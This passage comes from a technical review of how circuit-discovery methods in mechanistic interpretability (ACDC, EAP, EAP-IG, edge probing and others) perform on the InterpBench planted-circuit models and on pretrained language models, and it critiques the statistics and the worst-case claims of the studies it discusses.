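| EAP-IG over edge probing | 0.31 | 0.514 |

Gupta and colleagues say they used the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney U-test, which treats the two methods' scores as unrelated samples. The published p-values don't fit that test. With 16 scores on each side, an effect of 0.541 would give a p-value of about 0.7, not the published 0.028. The published values look like results of Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which compares two methods task by task. The smallest value in the table is 1/32,768, the lowest that test can give for 16 tasks. A paired test is the better choice because every method ran on the same networks. It can also detect a fairly consistent advantage when the margins are negligible, as with ACDC over edge probing.

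Making ten comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. After Holm's correction, a standard adjustment, six results remain significant: the four against EAP, and the wins of ACDC and EAP-IG over component probing. ACDC, EAP-IG and edge probing therefore have no clear order. Gupta and colleagues take the p-value of 0.099 to mean that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but 16 tasks, several with the same circuit, are too few to establish that two methods are equal.

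ACDC's advantage over component probing also needs a qualification, because some of it comes from how edges are scored. Component probing doesn't choose edges, so Gupta and colleagues count an edge as selected whenever the method keeps the components at both ends. If two components both belong to the circuit but have no labelled edge between them, correctly keeping both counts as an error on that edge.

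### What small gradients can do to a ranking

EAP came last by a wide margin, and Gupta and colleagues suspect the very small gradients in SIIT models. It is less obvious than it sounds why small gradients should matter. Seth and colleagues write EAP's score for the edge from $u$ to $v$ as

$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_v},$$

where $x_u$ and $x'_u$ are the clean and corrupted activations, $\mathcal{L}$ is the measured quantity, and the gradient comes from the clean run. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every gradient by 1,000 would leave it unchanged, unless some numbers became too small for the computer to represent accurately.

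EAP ranks edges less accurately when gradients shrink more on true edges than on false ones. In the earlier example of a component whose output switches the answer from "no" to "yes", EAP would give the edge a score of 0.0009, although its real effect is almost 1. A false edge that changes the probability by a steady 0.01 gets a score of 0.01, so EAP ranks it above the true one. EAP-IG, which Gupta and colleagues ran with ten points between the two inputs, gives the true edge a score of about 1.00 and ranks it above the false one.

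Subnetwork probing can fail in a different way, because it keeps an edge open only while the gradient of the task loss outweighs the sparsity penalty. If the response is flat near the usual activations, the penalty can start closing a necessary edge before the loss increases.

ACDC avoids both problems by making the whole swap and measuring the result. It also has an advantage unrelated to gradients, because it searches by swapping and SIIT trains these networks to respond correctly to swaps. The 2024 ranking may therefore partly reflect how closely each method resembles the training procedure.

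### Reruns and two new methods

In 2026, Tan and colleagues reran all five methods and added two more, using 15 InterpBench models and one of their own. They had first removed most of the repeated circuits, so these 16 tasks are more varied than the original 16.

One method is Graph Circuit Learning, the full version of the edge-scoring network described earlier, in which related edges can exchange information. Tan and colleagues trained it on 25 models with known circuits, then used it to score the edges of networks outside the training set. The other method adapts PGExplainer, a tool for explaining the predictions of graph neural networks. It fits a separate small network for each model, which learns from the model's weights which edges can be corrupted while preserving the model's output. Tan and colleagues used known circuits to choose the method's settings but not to fit these small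 networks.

Their main evaluation scored circuits at ten fixed sizes. The graph network reached a median edge AUROC of 0.946, with the middle half of the tasks between 0.841 and 0.980, and PGExplainer reached 0.950. EAP-IG scored higher than both, while ACDC and EAP scored slightly lower. When they used every possible threshold instead, ACDC scored highest and PGExplainer fell far behind. The table shows medians from this second evaluation, along with precision and recall when each method can return at most as many edges as the true circuit has.

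| Method | AUROC, all thresholds | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Graph network | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| Edge probing | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Component probing | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

(The graph network's AUROC comes from a different configuration than its precision and recall, because cross-validation picked another one for this evaluation.)

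EAP-IG has an AUROC of 0.97, but its circuits miss about 40% of the true edges. The median true circuit contains only 5.7% of its network's edges, so even a low false positive rate can add many wrong edges. In a graph of 1,000 edges with that proportion, 57 would be true and 943 false, and accepting just 5% of the false ones would add 47 wrong edges to the circuit.

ACDC and EAP-IG lead again, which supports the 2024 result, but EAP does not come last this time. EAP's mean AUROC over all thresholds is 0.896, well below its median of 0.960, so it seems to do well on most tasks and badly on a few. A different choice of tasks could therefore easily change its rank. The different settings may also explain the change, and nobody has tested the two explanations separately.

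Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to small models with planted circuits and leave larger, real-world models to future work.

### Testing the score itself on both kinds of model

Geng and colleagues (October 2026) come closest to a direct comparison, because they run the same experiment on planted circuits and pretrained language models. They test whether the better of two circuits gets the higher score on the usual faithfulness measure. If it doesn't, a better search won't help, because a search guided by that score will discard the better circuit even when it finds it.

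Four of the tasks use published circuits in language models. Three are in GPT-2 small: indirect object identification (IOI), completing a range of years with a later year (Greater-Than), and predicting the letters of an acronym. The fourth is in a four-layer model without MLP blocks that completes Python documentation (Docstring). The other ten tasks come from InterpBench.

Because this experiment works with edges, Geng and colleagues used the expanded InterpBench circuits, which keep every outgoing connection of each labelled component. They checked that each expanded circuit gave the same answers as the original under swaps, mean ablation and zero ablation, and the logits agreed to within $10^{-12}$. From the circuits that passed, they took the ten largest with categorical outputs. Expansion had increased the size of these circuits from 9–30 edges to 72–587.

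To test the score without relying on any discovery method, they made their own rival circuits:

1. Take the reference circuit, remove $k$ of its parts at random, and add $k$ parts from outside, so that the size stays the same. Here $k$ ranges from one part to 75% of the circuit.
2. Repeat this with 30 random seeds for each value of $k$, which gives up to 180 circuits per task and 16,110 pairs.
3. On 100 validation prompts, replace everything outside each circuit and measure the KL divergence between its output and the full model's. A smaller divergence means a better faithfulness score.
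4. On 100 other prompts, replace everything outside with activations from other prompts and count how often the circuit gives the full model's answer. (For Greater-Than, they count how often it gives a valid year.)

A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the better score does worse in step 4. Suppose one circuit has a divergence of 0.30 and agrees with the model on 96% of new prompts, while another has a divergence of 0.25 and agrees on 93%. This pair is misranked because the second circuit has the better (lower) divergence but agrees with the model less often.

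When step 3 used swaps, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the language-model tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on InterpBench. Eight of the ten InterpBench tasks had lower rates than any language-model task, and the 16.3% comes from one task, which rescales how often each token occurs. Adding up the published counts gives overall rates of 5.7% for the language models and 3.1% for InterpBench, or 2.0% without that task.

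A quarter of the misranked language-model pairs differed by 0.33 percentage points or less, which is one run in 300 on a single-answer task, so chance probably accounts for some of these mistakes. But the difference was at least five points in 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs on language models and in 1,138 of the 4,787 on InterpBench.

The type of ablation matters much more. The pooled rates rise to 15.5% and 6.0% with mean ablation, and to 32.1% and 33.2% with zero ablation. Step 4 always uses swaps, so the comparison favours swaps in step 3. Still, a researcher with only the InterpBench models would correctly conclude that zero ablation is a risky way to choose between circuits in GPT-2 small.

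Geng and colleagues attribute these misrankings to what they call context distortion. During the test, the parts of a circuit keep computing but receive unfamiliar inputs, and one circuit may perform better on these than another without being the better account of the model. To test this explanation, they chose 100 clear misrankings and restored some of the full model's signals that the test had replaced. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking on both old and new prompts (49 of 50 on language models and 47 of 50 on InterpBench). However, they allowed up to 50 attempts per case, and the largest restorations covered 80% of the eligible groups of connections, which brings both circuits close to the full model. The 60 cases where restoring about 5% was enough are stronger evidence. They acknowledge that a restored signal may carry information the circuit could not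 have computed.

### Where the two settings agree and where they part

Geng and colleagues also ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and extracted circuits of the same size as the reference. The table shows the percentage of the time that these circuits gave the right answer in step 4.

| Task | Reference | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 99.0 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 85.6 |
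| Greater-Than | 99.7 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Docstring | 34.0 | 27.9 | 34.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 |
| Acronym | 87.7 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 85.5 | 33.1 |
| InterpBench, average of ten | 99.0 | 86.7 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| InterpBench, lowest of ten | 97.3 | 25.8 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 93.9 |

EAP-IG beats EAP on all ten InterpBench tasks and on three of the four language-model tasks. This agreement suggests that SIIT is not the only cause of EAP's weakness. It is weaker evidence that the InterpBench models are realistic, because EAP's approximation can fail in any network that responds nonlinearly, realistic or not.

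Edge probing shows the clearest disagreement between InterpBench and pretrained models. Its score never falls below 93.9% on InterpBench, but it drops sharply on Acronym and comes last on IOI. The limit of 300 updates may have contributed, since that might be enough for a network with a few hundred edges but too few for GPT-2 small. A suite of small models will not reveal this kind of difficulty.

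The misranking rates among these discovered circuits differ even more. All of the following are for swaps.

| Method | Language models | InterpBench |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 2.5% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 8.4% |
| EAP | 15.9% | 7.2% |
| Edge probing | 13.2% | 16.2% |
| All four | 18.0% | 8.7% |

EAP-IG has the most misrankings on language models and the fewest on InterpBench, and edge probing shows the reverse. EAP-IG probably has so few on InterpBench because nearly all its circuits there agree with the full model on every prompt. These circuits tie at 100%, and a tie can't be a misranking. Edge probing's many misrankings on InterpBench hardly matter, because they lower the score by an average of only 0.12 points.

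Expanding the labelled circuits makes such ties more likely, because most of the added connections are probably unimportant. In the largest circuit, replacing one connection at random lowered average agreement only from 99.93% to 99.92%. Misranking rates therefore differ between the suites partly because a perfect score is easier to get in some than in others.

These results don't show whether planting the circuit made the networks unrealistic, because the networks also differ from GPT-2 small in other ways. As with node effects, testing ordinarily trained toy networks would help to separate the causes. This test doesn't require a known circuit, because step 4 uses only the network's own answers. If EAP-IG also reached 99.9% on the ordinary toy networks and edge probing never failed, scale would explain the contrast with GPT-2 small. If they behaved more like GPT-2 small, that would suggest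 SIIT caused the difference.

### Right edges and right behaviour

Language models have no answer key, so most benchmarks score a circuit on them by its behaviour. *MIB* covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question in GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Its faithfulness score compares a circuit $C$ with the full network $N$ and with the network when everything is ablated:

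$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is a difference between two answers' logits. A circuit that does as well as the full network scores 1. If $C_k$ is the circuit a method returns when it may keep a share $k$ of the edges, the two final scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert\,dk.$$

CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) rewards high performance, and CMD (integrated circuit–model distance) penalises any departure from the full network. A circuit that leaves out a harmful component might have $f = 1.2$, which raises its CPR but also adds to its CMD.

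The fifth model in *MIB* is an InterpBench-style network with a planted IOI circuit, scored by edge AUROC. This is the only comparison that uses the same task for planted and pretrained models. But it includes only one planted circuit, and AUROC measures something different from CPR and CMD. If a method did well on Llama and badly on the planted model, either the model or the score could be the cause.

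Overall, *MIB* finds that attribution methods, such as the EAP family, and methods that optimise a mask locate circuits best. Edge probing optimises a mask but was mediocre in the 2026 AUROC results. Tan and colleagues help explain this, because they calculated both kinds of score, average precision and CMD, on the same 16 planted models. Average precision summarises how many of the highest-ranked edges are correct, and a lower CMD is better.

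| Method | Average precision | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.615 | 0.054 |
| ACDC | 0.581 | 0.043 |
| PGExplainer | 0.553 | 0.105 |
| Edge probing | 0.509 | 0.047 |
| Graph network | 0.489 | 0.179 |
| EAP | 0.487 | 0.168 |
| Component probing | 0.352 | 0.138 |

Edge probing comes second on behaviour and fourth on finding the right edges. The rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.7, so behaviour is a reasonable guide to accuracy but a poor substitute for it. The apparent disagreement about mask optimisation may therefore come more from the choice of score than from any difference between planted and pretrained models. A suite like InterpBench is probably most useful for showing how far to trust the scores that researchers have to use on language models.

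In Tan and colleagues' results, CPR and CMD add up to 0.999 for every method, which is the width of the range of circuit sizes they tested. That happens only if $f$ practically never exceeds 1, meaning that no circuit noticeably outperforms its full network. The quantity they measured may be unable to exceed 1. If it can, the sums suggest that these networks have no components that lower the right answer's score. In this respect they would differ from GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found heads in the IOI circuit that lower the score of the correct name.

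### Is InterpBench a worst-case test?

Gupta and colleagues make the worst-case claim that a method which fails on this suite will not give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models. The claim rests on the suite being an easy case, since each network is tiny and has one prominent circuit.

The argument holds only if these models are easier than language models in every way that matters to the method. They probably are easier for a method that swaps components, but they may be harder for one that relies on gradients at the clean input, and EAP is close to a counterexample. On two of Geng and colleagues' InterpBench tasks, EAP's circuits gave the model's answer only 25.8% and 59.1% of the time, while the planted circuits did so at least 99.9% of the time. On the four language-model tasks, EAP was never more than nine points below the published circuit. The two InterpBench results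 were therefore a poor guide to how EAP does on GPT-2 small. This evidence is limited because GPT-2 small is far from state of the art and a circuit can give the right answers with the wrong edges. But Gupta and colleagues' claim is about faithful results, and by that standard EAP did fairly well on GPT-2 small.

They also seem to be inconsistent in applying the claim that a method that fails on these models will fail on larger ones. If that were true, a poor result for sparse autoencoders would have been informative, yet they left those out as unsuited to such small models. *MIB* later tested language models directly and found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons at locating a program's variables, and that distributed alignment search did best.

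One can more easily defend the weaker claim that a method's failure on InterpBench is a reason to find out why it failed. For EAP, one could divide the logits by a constant greater than 1 before computing the gradients, which makes the network less confident without changing its top answer. If EAP then ranked the edges correctly, its failure would come from the confidence that training produced, and would be weak evidence about how EAP performs on a language model that is usually unsure of the next word. If EAP still failed, and also returned circuits with the wrong behaviour in ordinary toy networks, the problem would more likely be in the method.
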